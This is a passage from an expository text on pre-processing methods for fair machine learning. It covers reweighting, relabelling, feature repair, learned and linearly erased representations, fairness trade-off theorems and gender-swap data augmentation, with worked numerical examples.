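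The corrected method, local relabelling, ranks applicants within each programme and changes borderline outcomes until men and women both reach the fair rate. In this example, it changes 50 women from rejected to accepted and 50 men from accepted to rejected, leaving overall acceptance rates of 24% for women and 36% for men. Ordinary relabelling would make 110 swaps to bring both sexes to 30%. If medicine stayed about 20 points harder to enter, women's acceptance rate would then be roughly 12 points higher than that of men applying to the same programme. A matching version of preferential sampling copies and deletes borderline records within each programme.

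On the census data, the ordinary methods overshot in this way when Žliobaitė and colleagues treated age, working hours or marital status as a legitimate reason for income differences. The local methods brought the unexplained gap close to zero for nearly every explanation the researchers tried, and reduced accuracy by at most 5%. They worked less well on Dutch census data, where sex was only weakly related to most other attributes.

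No calculation can determine which explanations are legitimate, and Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that to the law or to experts in the field. In the census data, family relationship explains much of the income gap, but two of its values are "husband" and "wife", so it largely indicates the person's sex. An explanation can also hide an earlier injustice. If schools had steered girls away from computing, the method would still count the 12 points as explained.

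### Who pays for reweighting

Reweighting can also move errors from one group to another. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) studied this using simulated data in which all the labels were accurate, so any harm had to come from the weights.

Ionescu and colleagues simulated two groups and a positive label that, in their medical examples, means an illness. In group B, 10% of people had the label. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the population, and about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of its members had the label, which gives six conditions. A person's chance of having the label also depended on three features unrelated to group. For each condition, they generated 10,000 people, trained models on 7,000 and tested them on the other 3,000, and repeated this 3,000 times. They trained six classifiers with and without weights: two versions of logistic regression, a decision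 tree, two methods that combine many trees, and a small neural network.

The weights made almost no difference when the groups had equal rates of illness, but they improved the usual fairness measures when the rates differed. With logistic regression, the gap in false negative rates fell from 15.8 to 2.6 percentage points when group A had the lower rate of illness, and from 10.3 to 2.1 points when it had the higher rate. However, the models also missed more ill people in the group with the higher rate than they had without the weights.

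| Group with the higher rate | Its rate | Shift in log-odds | Rise in false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% minority | 13.5% | −0.26 | 6.1 points | 82 |
| Half of the population | 13.5% | −0.16 | 3.6 points | 48 |
| Half of the population | 10% | −0.18 | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% majority | 10% | −0.07 | 2.0 points | 20 |

The harm was greatest for a minority with a high rate of illness, whose false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. The gap between the minority and the majority narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from this rise and only a quarter from better results for the majority.

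The weights themselves explain the pattern. The odds of a positive label are its probability divided by the probability of a negative one. Within a group, reweighting multiplies the odds by the weight of a positive record divided by the weight of a negative one, and that ratio works out as the overall odds divided by the group's own odds. On a logarithmic scale,

shift = log-odds in the whole population − log-odds in the group.

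Each group's rate of positive labels therefore moves towards the overall rate. A large group largely determines the overall rate, so its own rate is already close and hardly changes, while a small group's rate moves further. In the lender's file, 49% of all borrowers have a positive label, and the weights multiply the odds of a positive label by 2.24 for the minority and by 0.96 for everyone else.

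In the simulation, 10.7% of people were ill overall when the minority's rate was 13.5%. The resulting shift of −0.26 multiplies a minority member's odds by 0.77. A model that flags anyone with at least a 50% risk will then flag minority members only if their unweighted risk is at least 57%, so it misses ill minority members whose unweighted risk is between 50% and 57%. The formula is exact only in large samples and for a logistic regression that includes group membership and has the right form. The number of extra missed cases also depends on how many ill people have risks near the cutoff, which is why the two equal-sized groups in the table differ.

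Overall accuracy would not have revealed any of this, because it changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for every classifier and condition. Among 10,000 members of the high-rate minority, the weighted logistic regression flagged about 154 fewer people. Of those, 82 were ill and 72 would have been false alarms, so the new mistakes and the avoided ones nearly cancelled out.

Something similar happened between groups when the minority had the lower rate. The minority's false negative rate fell by 11.2 points, while the majority's rose by 2.0 points. In a population of 10,000, that is about 16 fewer missed cases in the minority and 16 more in the majority.

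The other classifiers behaved much like logistic regression. Reweighting raised the false negative rate for a high-rate minority by 3.9 to 6.2 points across the six classifiers. Without weights, the decision tree had almost no gap in that condition (0.3 points), but reweighting created one of 4.3 points to the minority's disadvantage.

The simulated data were much simpler than real data. The three other features were unrelated to group, so a model could tell the groups apart only by the group label. Many hospitals leave race out of their models, and then the shift would have to work through proxies, with less predictable results. Ionescu and colleagues also used a single cutoff and did not test combinations of groups, where small numbers could make the weights more extreme. They recommend that developers compare each group's error rates before and after reweighting. They also suggest that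 a separate cutoff for each group may equalise missed cases more directly, though they did not test this.

### Postpartum depression

Ionescu and colleagues stress that the same shift can help if the labels undercount a group's illness. Suppose that 13.5% of a minority are ill but doctors diagnose only half of them. The minority's recorded rate is then 6.75%, which makes it appear lower than the 10% for everyone else. If the minority makes up 20% of the file, reweighting multiplies its recorded odds of illness by 1.4. A full correction would require a factor of about 2.2, so reweighting only partly corrects the undercount.

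The direction of the ethnic difference in postpartum depression risk is in dispute. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (Wong, Saini and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that women from ethnic minorities in the United States are at greater risk but less likely to be screened or treated. A model trained on diagnoses and prescriptions will therefore tend to rate white women as being at higher risk.

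In 2021, Park and others tried reweighting on records of that kind from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It reduced the bias between Black and white women's risk scores more than leaving out race did, according to *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025). *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models* (2022) reports that the ratio of the two groups' selection rates rose from 0.31 to 0.79 and the gap in their true positive rates shrank from 19 points to 2. If the diagnoses missed many Black women, these changes were in the right direction.

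Wong and colleagues used a different label, the result of a depression questionnaire that Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, gives every patient after a live birth. This label depends much less on access to care. Among 19,430 patients, the odds of screening positive were higher for minority patients than for non-Hispanic white patients, by a factor of 1.47 on one of the two questionnaires and 1.38 on the other. Models without weights flagged minority patients 23.8 percentage points more often, and reweighting cut that difference to 2.2 points.

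It is unclear whether a smaller difference is better here. If minority patients really are at greater risk, the weighted models understate their need. The unweighted models seem to overstate it, because odds 1.47 times as high can produce a difference of at most about 10 percentage points. The questionnaire may also undercount some cases, since Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women in cities reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses.

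A hospital can try to correct its weights using published estimates of how common a condition is. Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for the bedside*, were preparing a model of postpartum depression for use at an academic medical centre, where 9.8% of patients in 2019 had a recorded case. They suspected that this figure reflected how many patients got treatment, so for some of their weights they replaced it with the rate of one in seven reported in the literature. This increases the weight of every recorded case by nearly half, but it does so equally in both groups and still assumes that the groups have the same true rate. They eventually left race out of the model, partly because reviewers doubted that clinicians would know how to interpret it as a predictor.

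### Newer ways to choose weights and labels

Kamiran and Calders's formula needs groups and labels that fall into categories. It can't handle a numerical outcome such as a student's grade average, because a given value may occur only once in the file. *FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) replaces the formula's counts with densities, which measure how many records lie close to a given value. This allows for numerical outcomes and also numerical attributes, such as age. When the outcome and the attribute are both categories, the results match those of the original weights.

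Xi and Yu measured separation, a general form of equalized odds that requires predictions not to depend on group among people with the same true outcome. They used a ratio that equals 1 when a model satisfies separation. In records of 22,407 American law students, the weights lowered the ratio from 1.24 to 1.03 for predictions of first-year grades, with almost no loss of accuracy. In data on crime in 1,994 communities, the ratio fell from 1.58 to 1.10, but the share of variation the model explained dropped from 63% to 56%.

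They also proved that the weights produce separation in the training data if the other features are unrelated to group among people with the same outcome. For the law students, this would mean that admission test scores are unrelated to race among students with the same grades, which is a strong assumption. If it holds, the weighted model ignores group membership and the groups have equal error rates, but their selection rates still differ if their base rates do. The same weights can therefore lead to different kinds of equality, depending on how the features relate to group.

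Other methods give each record its own weight. *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions, which estimate how removing one training record would change a model's errors in each group. This avoids retraining the model thousands of times. The method lowers the weight of records that widen the gap between groups and leaves the rest alone, within limits that the developer sets on the loss of performance. In tests of logistic regression on seven datasets with four fairness measures, the more flexible version more than halved the gap in 19 of the 28 combinations and widened it in none. Accuracy rose from 82.6% to 83.1% on census incomes and fell from 65.2% to 64.4% on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. Because the weights are fitted to one trained model, the method is harder to use for somebody who prepares a dataset without knowing what others will train on it.

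*GFLC* (2025), a newer relabelling method, scores each possible label change partly by its effect on demographic parity, measured as the lowest group's positive rate divided by the highest group's. Among the ten applicants, this ratio starts at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Accepting one more woman would raise it to 0.75, while rejecting one accepted man would raise it only to 0.67. Kamiran and Calders's method always makes both changes together.

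Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, use a genetic algorithm to search for weights. It starts with 20 random sets of weights, trains a model with each, and combines and alters the most successful sets over 50 generations. They compared the evolved weights with the standard weights and with equal weights on 11 datasets, scoring each method by the range and quality of the trade-offs it offered between performance and fairness. The evolved weights beat both alternatives on 10 datasets when the aims were accuracy and demographic parity, but on only 2 when the fairness aim concerned false negatives instead.

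The standard weights did not score significantly better than equal weights in this comparison, but this is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the score favours variety. The genetic algorithm tried many different sets of weights, whereas the 1,000 models trained with the standard weights differed only in their random seeds.

Saini and colleagues suspect that the evolved weights did best on demographic parity because a model can easily improve on that measure without helping anyone. In their invented example, group A has two people and group B has four. The model first accepts nobody from A and three people from B, two of whom deserve it. After reweighting, it accepts one person from B and still nobody from A. The gap in selection rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25, and accuracy stays at 67%. Neither measure shows that a deserving member of B has lost a place while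 nobody in A has gained anything, which is a case of levelling down.

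## Removing group information from the features

The lender's postcodes revealed who belonged to the minority, and reweighting or relabelling the data would leave those postcodes in the file. Other corrections change the features so that a model can no longer use them to predict which group a person belongs to. These corrections range from deleting one column to rewriting every record.

### Deleting the sensitive attribute

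Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree on four datasets, with and without the sensitive attribute, and measured the gap in positive predictions between groups.

| Dataset | Gap with the attribute | Gap without it |
|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | 16.48 points | 16.65 points |
| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.91 points | 17.92 points |
| German credit | 11.09 points | 9.32 points |
| US communities and crime | 40.14 points | 38.07 points |

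Removing the sex attribute halved the gap in the Dutch census data but left it unchanged in the American census data. Kamiran and Calders call the remaining gap the redlining effect, after the American practice of refusing mortgages in districts where mainly minorities lived. They do not explain why the two datasets differ, but the likely reason is that the American data contains stronger proxies for sex. A model can still infer sex from the values "husband" and "wife" in the American data, whereas most attributes in the Dutch data reveal little about it.

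The strength of the proxy matters a great deal. Suppose an employer had equal numbers of male and female applicants and, purely out of prejudice, hired 60% of the men and 30% of the women. A developer deletes sex, but the file still shows who worked part-time, which 80% of the women and 20% of the men did. The hiring rate is then 36% among part-timers and 54% among full-timers. A model that sees only this feature gives women an average score of 39.6% and men 50.4%. For two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no proxy,

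surviving gap = original gap × (difference in the proxy between groups)²,

or 30 × 0.6² = 10.8 points. If 60% of the women and 40% of the men had worked part-time, only 1.2 points would survive, while a perfect proxy would preserve all 30. A cutoff can make things worse. If the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50%, it will see 80% of the men and 20% of the women, which is twice the original gap.

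A developer can also delete the proxies. Kamiran and Calders removed the most closely correlated attributes one by one, which reduced both the gap between groups and the accuracy. Nearly all their resampling, reweighting and relabelling methods gave a better trade-off between the two. Deletion works better when the data has few proxies. In *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017) kept only age and education alongside sex in the American census data, and dropping sex then reduced the gap substantially.

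A feature unrelated to either group or label can still change how fair a model is. In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) constructed an example with 12 people in two groups. Without such a feature, the most accurate model wrongly accepts one person from each group. With it, the model can correct its mistake in only one group, which creates a gap in false positive rates. They also proved that adding the same feature to a different set of features can have the opposite effect. A developer therefore can't judge a feature on its own and has to compare the model's errors with and without it.

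### Changing the sensitive attribute instead

Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, keep the sensitive attribute but falsify some of its values. Their method, Correlation Tuning, takes people from the favoured group who have a positive label and records them as members of the other group, until group and label are uncorrelated. The number of changes needed is

(accepted men × rejected women − rejected men × accepted women) / all rejected.

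If an employer accepted 40 of 50 men and 20 of 50 women, the developer would re-record (40 × 30 − 10 × 20) / 40 = 25 accepted men as women. The data would then have 15 of 25 men and 45 of 75 women accepted, a rate of 60% for both. A second version searches for a different number of changes to offset the influence of proxies.

Across ten prediction tasks and six kinds of model, the true positive rate of disadvantaged groups rose by 17.5% on average. For single protected attributes, the gap in selection rates shrank by 46.9% and the gap in true positive rates by 51.0%. Xiao and colleagues report that these results beat those of five leading methods by more than three percentage points.

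Correlation Tuning changes only the column that records sex or race, so a model trained without that column will learn exactly what it would have learned before. The method can therefore help only where the finished model is allowed to use a person's sex or race, which the law often forbids in hiring or lending.

### Aligning each feature across groups

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, proposed to keep the proxies but remove what they reveal. Their repair gives a feature the same distribution in every group while preserving the order of people within each group. Suppose three men scored 50, 60 and 70 on a test and three women scored 40, 50 and 60. The procedure is:

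1. Rank the people within each group.
2. At each rank, find the midpoint of the two groups' scores. (With more than two groups, use the median.)
3. Give everyone at that rank the midpoint as their new score.

The lowest man and the lowest woman both get 45, the middle pair 55 and the highest pair 65. Knowing that someone scored 65 now doesn't help predict their sex. The labels don't change, so a model can still learn how scores relate to outcomes.

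The groups may also differ in spread. Feldman and colleagues imagine an admissions test on which women average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The repaired scores average 475 with a standard deviation of 75 for both groups. A man with 500 and a woman with 750 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get 625.

The repair rests on a link between proxies and unequal selection. Suppose a model selects 50% of men and 40% of women, just at the limit of the four-fifths rule. Someone could use its decisions to guess sex, by calling everyone selected a man and everyone rejected a woman. That guess is wrong for 40% of the women and 50% of the men, an average of 45%. So if no method can guess sex from the features with an average error of 45% or less, no model that selects 40% of women can breach the rule. In general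 the threshold is

1/2 − β/8,

where β is the selection rate of the disadvantaged group. When a model selects only 4% of women, the threshold rises to 49.5%, and hardly any real dataset would pass.

After a full repair of a single feature, nobody can do better than 50% at guessing a person's group from it. But Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. Suppose half of the men and half of the women have high scores, and half of each have long experience, so neither feature needs repair. If the men with high scores are the ones with long experience, while the women with high scores have short experience, the two features together reveal everyone's sex. A developer should therefore rerun the proxy test on the repaired file with all the features included.

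The repair also assumes that people at the same rank in their groups are equally able. In the small example, the lowest man and the middle woman both scored 50 before the repair and are ten points apart after it. That is reasonable if every woman's original score was ten points too low, but a mistake if everyone's score was accurate.

A partial repair moves each score only part of the way:

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × fully repaired score.

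With λ = 0.5, the men's scores become 47.5, 57.5 and 67.5 and the women's 42.5, 52.5 and 62.5, so the gap shrinks from ten points to five. A second version moves people only to values that already exist in the data, not to points between them. It can reverse the order of two people in the same group, but it gave similar results.

### What the repair cost

Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as the average of a model's accuracy on positive and negative labels, so guessing scores 50%. On the US census data, full repair by sex lowered usefulness from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, full repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the difference comes from the data. When full repair removes this much usefulness, a developer would have to settle for a partial repair or choose another method.

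Repairing the census data for sex and race together reduced its usefulness about as much as the more damaging of the two separate repairs. The developer ranks people within each combination of sex and race, such as non-white women, so the data must include enough people in every combination, as the census data did.

These results cover only numbers and ordered categories, because the method works by ranking values. Feldman and colleagues removed unordered features such as occupation before their census test, so the test does not show how well the repair would work on data that still contained "husband" and "wife".

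The repair also has a legal weakness. An employer must know a new applicant's group to adjust their score, and two applicants with the same test result may get different scores because of their race, which the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids in employment tests. Feldman and colleagues point out that a developer can instead rank people within a category other than race. Texas does something similar when it guarantees places at the state university to the top tenth of every high-school class. The rule compares students with others at their school without using race, but its effect on racial gaps depends on how closely school and race are correlated.

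### Learned representations

Feldman and colleagues fixed their transformation in advance, whereas Zemel and others had proposed in 2013 to learn one from the data. Their method chooses a small number of prototypes, which are typical points among the features, and describes each person by how strongly they belong to each one. A developer then trains a model on these membership strengths instead of the original features.

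An algorithm chooses the prototypes to minimise a sum of three terms:

total loss = A<sub>z</sub> × L<sub>z</sub> + A<sub>x</sub> × L<sub>x</sub> + A<sub>y</sub> × L<sub>y</sub>.

- L<sub>z</sub> is the group term. It adds up, over the prototypes, the difference between the two groups' average membership.
- L<sub>x</sub> is the reconstruction term, the squared distance between people's original features and the features rebuilt from their memberships.
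- L<sub>y</sub> is the prediction term, the error in predicting the label from the memberships.

The A's set how much each term counts. Calmon and colleagues used the weights Zemel and others recommend: 50 for the group term, 0.01 for reconstruction and 1 for prediction.

Suppose three prototypes have scores of 80%, 50% and 20%, and both groups have average memberships in them of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Each group's average score is then 0.2 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 20% = 47%, however much the groups' original features differed. Selection rates can still differ once the developer applies a cutoff, because the scores may be more spread out in one group than in the other.

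In Feldman and colleagues' comparison, their repair gave higher accuracy than the learned representation at every level of fairness, on both the census and the credit data. Part of that lead came from their ordinary logistic regression, which even when trained on unrepaired data was fairer and more accurate than the logistic regression Zemel and others used as a baseline, perhaps because it gave positive and negative labels equal weight.

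Later researchers replaced prototypes with neural networks. They trained one network to produce the representation and a second, called the adversary, to predict the group from it. They penalised the first network whenever the adversary predicted correctly.

### Calmon and colleagues' optimised transformation

A learned representation describes each person by a list of memberships, which can't be read as ages or occupations. To keep the original columns, Calmon and colleagues give each type of record a set of probabilities for staying the same or changing into other types. For example, their method may leave the record of a 30-year-old with a low income unchanged 90% of the time and change the income to high the other 10%.

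The algorithm chooses these probabilities to solve

minimise Δ(new data, old data)

subject to |P(ŷ | group 1) / P(ŷ | group 2) − 1| ≤ ε

and E[δ | group, features, label] ≤ c.

The first line keeps the data useful. Δ measures how far the overall mix of features and labels has shifted, and Calmon and colleagues computed it as half the sum of the absolute changes in each record type's share. The second line limits discrimination. With ε = 0.05, if 40% of one group have a positive label after the transformation, the other group's share must be between about 38% and 42%. The third line protects individuals by limiting changes to their records. δ is the penalty for each change, and its expected value must stay below a limit c for every type of person.

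Without the third line, the algorithm could solve the problem by replacing everyone's record with one drawn at random from the whole population. The overall mix would not change and the groups would be identical, but each record would be unrelated to the person it described.

The developer must decide which changes are tolerable. For the COMPAS dataset on reoffending, Calmon and colleagues set a penalty of 10,000 for moving someone by more than one age category or for recording a non-reoffender as a reoffender. The penalty for recording a reoffender as a non-reoffender was only 2. These numbers are value judgements, and the method at least requires the developer to write them down.

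On COMPAS, dropping race reduced the gap with almost no loss of accuracy, but much of the gap remained. The optimised transformation brought the gap close to the chosen limits but lost more accuracy than the learned representation did. On the census data, the learned representation with its recommended weights reduced the gap only a little. Other weights could reduce it further, but with a large loss of accuracy, so Calmon and colleagues do not claim that their method is better overall.

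These methods also randomly transform new applicants' records before they reach the model. Two applicants with identical records can therefore get different decisions, which a lender may find hard to defend. The guarantee is strongest if the model can use group membership. If the law requires the developer to withhold that information from the model, the gap between groups is harder to control.

### Removing a direction from word vectors

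Text has no column for sex to delete, but word vectors associate "nurse" with women more than men. In 2016, Bolukbasi and others proposed to remove this association geometrically. They took pairs such as "she" and "he", found the direction in which the vectors of each pair mainly differ, and called it the gender direction, g. For each word that should be neutral, they subtracted the part of its vector that lies along g:

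new vector = v − (v · g) × g.

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0) and the vector for "nurse" is (0.4, 0.7). The component of "nurse" along g is 0.4, and subtracting it leaves (0, 0.7). This new vector is equally far from "she" and "he" if the vectors for those two words differ only in the sign of their first coordinate. A further step makes the two words in pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" equally distant from every gender-neutral word. Crowd workers judged 19% of the analogies generated from the original vectors to be stereotyped, compared with 6% of those generated from the new vectors.

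Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that most of the bias remained after this correction. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "hairdresser", because these words resemble each other in many other directions. When they grouped the corrected vectors of the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters, the clusters matched the words' original male or female bias for 92.5% of the words. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 biased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with about 89% accuracy. The correction had removed the bias only as measured along g, the direction its developers also used to check the result.

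### Linear erasure

One response was to remove more directions by training a linear classifier to predict the group, deleting the direction it relies on, and repeating the process with a new classifier. These repeated deletions damage the vectors. In a test on BERT, an early language model, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions to hide words' parts of speech, but a classifier could still predict them better than chance.

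*LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that needs a single calculation and removed only 17 dimensions in the same test. It relies on a theorem about linear predictors, which multiply each feature by a fixed number and add up the results. Under a convex loss, such as the one that logistic regression minimises, some linear predictor of group membership can beat a constant guess if and only if the groups' average feature vectors differ. The proof uses the fact that a linear predictor's average loss on the people in a group is at least as high as it would be if they all had the group's average features. If both groups have the same average, the predictor would then give everyone the same output, which is no better than a constant guess.

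The method therefore has to equalise the averages while moving the vectors as little as possible. It first rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. In the rescaled data it finds the directions that covary with the group, removes them and reverses the rescaling. As a formula,

new x = x − W<sup>+</sup> P W (x − μ),

where μ is the average vector, W does the rescaling, W<sup>+</sup> reverses it, and P picks out the part that covaries with the group. With two groups, P removes at most one direction.

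The guarantee does not extend to non-linear predictors. Suppose everyone in group A has the value 5, while half of group B has 0 and half has 10. Both groups average 5, so linear erasure would change nothing, but a rule based on the distance from 5 would identify everyone's group. Equal averages also do not ensure equal selection rates. A cutoff at 7 would select nobody from group A and half of group B.

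*LEACE* conjectures that erasing a concept from the features so that no non-linear predictor can recover it is intractable in general without detailed knowledge of how the data arose. It notes that earlier attempts protected against the kind of non-linear predictor they were designed for, but not against other kinds.

In one fairness test, a classifier had to predict people's professions from short biographies. Erasing gender from BERT's vectors lowered the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap also rose to 0.158, only about a fifth below its original value. The second result is the relevant one for pre-processing, because whoever receives the corrected data will train a new model on them.

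### Why erasure leaves gaps within each label

LEACE equalises averages over everyone, but a true positive rate is calculated only among people with the same true label. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that if the label and the sensitive attribute are associated, erasure over the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the label or leave some linear trace of the attribute among people who share a label.

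He and colleagues studied privacy rather than fairness, but the mathematics is the same. Their main example uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task is to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one.

Suppose a score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for everyone else, whether or not they have a tube. It then averages 0.88 among patients with tubes and 0.11 among the rest. To equalise those averages without changing the gap between ill and healthy patients' scores within each group, erasure must lower the scores of patients with tubes by 0.77 relative to the others. Among patients with a collapsed lung, those with tubes now tend to score lower. The score also becomes less useful, because an ill patient with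 a tube now scores on average only 0.23 above a healthy patient without one, instead of 1.

The experimental results were consistent with this. After LEACE was applied to X-ray data, an attacker who saw only the resulting data did worse at detecting chest tubes than one who knew only the diagnosis, so an ordinary audit would have passed the data. However, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs with four image models, and found similar traces in all four. The stronger the association between the two attributes, the more the results of an audit of the whole population differed from those of an audit within each label.

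Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the groups' average features separately within each label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear models had lost under LEACE, and left about as much trace of the tubes within each diagnosis as LEACE did. By design, it keeps the association that comes from the label, so it suits a developer who trusts the labels and wants equalized odds. Someone who believes prejudice shaped the labels would want that association removed. Like LEACE, it offers no guarantee against non-linear predictors, and its guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit it.

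### The price of equal selection rates

No method of changing features can avoid a limit that Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. If a model satisfies demographic parity, then

error in group 1 + error in group 2 ≥ difference in base rates.

If 60% of one group and 30% of another would repay, a model that approves 45% of each must be wrong about at least 15% of each group. Changing the shared approval rate can lower the minimum error rate for one group only by raising it at least as much for the other. The two error rates therefore sum to at least 30 percentage points, and at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more.

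With equal quotas, the invented lender made errors for 21% of group 1 and 15% of group 2, a sum of 36 percentage points. With a single cutoff, the sum was only 18 points, lower than any model with equal selection rates could achieve. The overall error rate may not reveal this difference. If group 2 made up a tenth of applicants and had a 30% error rate, while group 1 had no errors, the overall error rate would be just 3%.

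If parity is only approximate, the limit falls by the remaining gap in selection rates between groups. Zhao and Gordon tested an adversarial representation on census income data, where the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
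| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points |

The limit does not explain the rising errors, although Zhao and Gordon take them as confirmation of their theory. The uncorrected model's errors already added up to 27.5 points, above the limit of 19.7 set by the difference in base rates. Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the gap and lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 5 to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely narrowed the gap further. A developer should therefore try several weights and stop where the gap levels off.

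The limit does not apply when base rates are equal. It is also based on errors measured against the recorded labels, so it means less if those labels reflect prejudice.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor has equal error rates in both groups even when base rates differ, because it makes no errors in either. Zhao and Gordon proved that making the groups' representations alike brings their error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the same rule suits both groups. In their own experiment, the difference between men's and women's error rates stayed at about 11 percentage points throughout, so those conditions evidently did not hold.

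### No representation is fair for every later task

Lechner and colleagues proved that, in general, a data owner cannot transform a dataset once, hand it to anyone, and guarantee that every model trained on it will be fair. Zemel and others had hoped that this was possible.

A representation that ensures demographic parity in one population may not ensure it in another. Suppose a representation sorts applicants into "strong" and "weak", and half of each group was strong in the data used to design it. A model that approves the strong applicants then selects 50% of each group. If 70% of one group's applicants and 40% of the other's are strong at another branch, the same model has a gap of 30 percentage points there. Lechner and colleagues showed that for any rule that approves some people and rejects others, some population exists in which the gap is nearly as large as possible. Only a representation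 that is identical for everyone can therefore guarantee demographic parity in every population.

Equalized odds can fail even if the population never changes. Suppose a representation allows perfect predictions of who will repay a loan, which 60% of one group and 30% of the other will do. The bank also wants to predict who will answer an advertisement, which half of each group will do regardless of whether they repay. If the bank used the repayment predictions to choose who gets the advertisement, it would reach 60% of the people who would respond in one group and only 30% in the other. Lechner and colleagues proved that if a representation allows perfect predictions for two tasks on the same population, it can guarantee equalized odds for every model on both tasks only if the groups have equal base rates in each.

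"Every" includes models built by someone who wants to discriminate. A user who seeks only accuracy would predict responses directly, and perfect predictions satisfy equalized odds. Such users need a weaker guarantee, and Lechner and colleagues treat them separately.

Their theorems still allow a representation to guarantee demographic parity for any model if the designer knows the population and it stays fixed. To guarantee equalized odds, the designer also needs labels for the task in question. *Fair Representation* (2021) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about unknown tasks, but its guarantees are exact only where the fairness criteria do not conflict with one another, and approximate elsewhere.

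A hospital or bank that publishes a transformed dataset should state which population it used to fit the transformation and, if it used labels, which task they were for. It should also store the original features securely, because a new population may require a new transformation, and nobody can fit one to data that have lost the relevant information.

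## Correcting text and image collections for large models

Reweighting, relabelling and feature repair all start from a table with one column for the group and another for the label. A crawl of web pages or captioned photographs has neither column, so a developer has to infer a person's sex from words such as "she" or from how the person looks. The developer also has no single outcome rate to equalise, because a language model learns to predict every word and an image model learns to match every picture to its caption. The finished model may draft job advertisements for one user and summarise medical notes for another. Lechner and colleagues proved that no representation is fair for every later task, and the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know what those tasks will be.

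A collection of a billion captions is too large to check by hand, so a program has to make every correction, and nobody sees most of its mistakes.

### Swapping gendered words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds a copy of each sentence with the genders exchanged. Take the sentence "The engineer finished his report."

1. Look up each word in a list of gendered pairs. The list contains "his".
2. Replace it with its counterpart, which gives "The engineer finished her report."
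3. Train the model on both sentences.

Suppose a corpus has 900 sentences that link engineers to male words and 100 that link them to female words. Augmentation adds a gender-swapped copy of each sentence, which gives 1,000 of each kind. A variant called counterfactual data substitution replaces about half the sentences, chosen at random, with their swapped versions. This gives about 500 of each kind and keeps the corpus the same size. A one-sided version trains an existing model further on the swapped sentences alone. Because 90% of those link engineers to female words, too much of this training could reverse the stereotype.

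Swapping gendered words can make true sentences about real people false. The list contains "her" and "husband" but not "Marie Curie," so the program changes "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with her husband" to "Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize with his wife." The new sentence is false, and its pronoun doesn't fit the name. Changing the name as well would produce a laureate who never existed. A developer could skip sentences about real people, but biographies and news would then keep whatever imbalance they had.

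Grammar causes further errors. "Her" should become "his" in "her report" but "him" in "I thanked her". In Spanish, articles and adjectives have to change along with the noun.

The method dates from the late 2010s. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhao and others with showing in 2018 that swaps reduced gender bias in programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. Lu and others extended the idea to other language tasks, and in 2019 Zmigrod and others adapted it to languages with richer grammar. Later researchers found that swapping often made models less fluent.

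Parihar and colleagues tried to prevent that loss of fluency. They swapped the gendered words in a collection of news commentary, then had a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each sentence with more natural context. They discarded the 30% of rewritten sentences whose meaning the model being corrected was least certain about, and trained that model on the rest. They tested the models on StereoSet, a benchmark that measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite (50% means no preference) and how often it prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

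| | BERT: stereotyped | BERT: meaningful | GPT-2: stereotyped | GPT-2: meaningful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.0% | 79.9% | 63.2% | 77.5% |
| Plain swapping | 58.6% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 69.6% |
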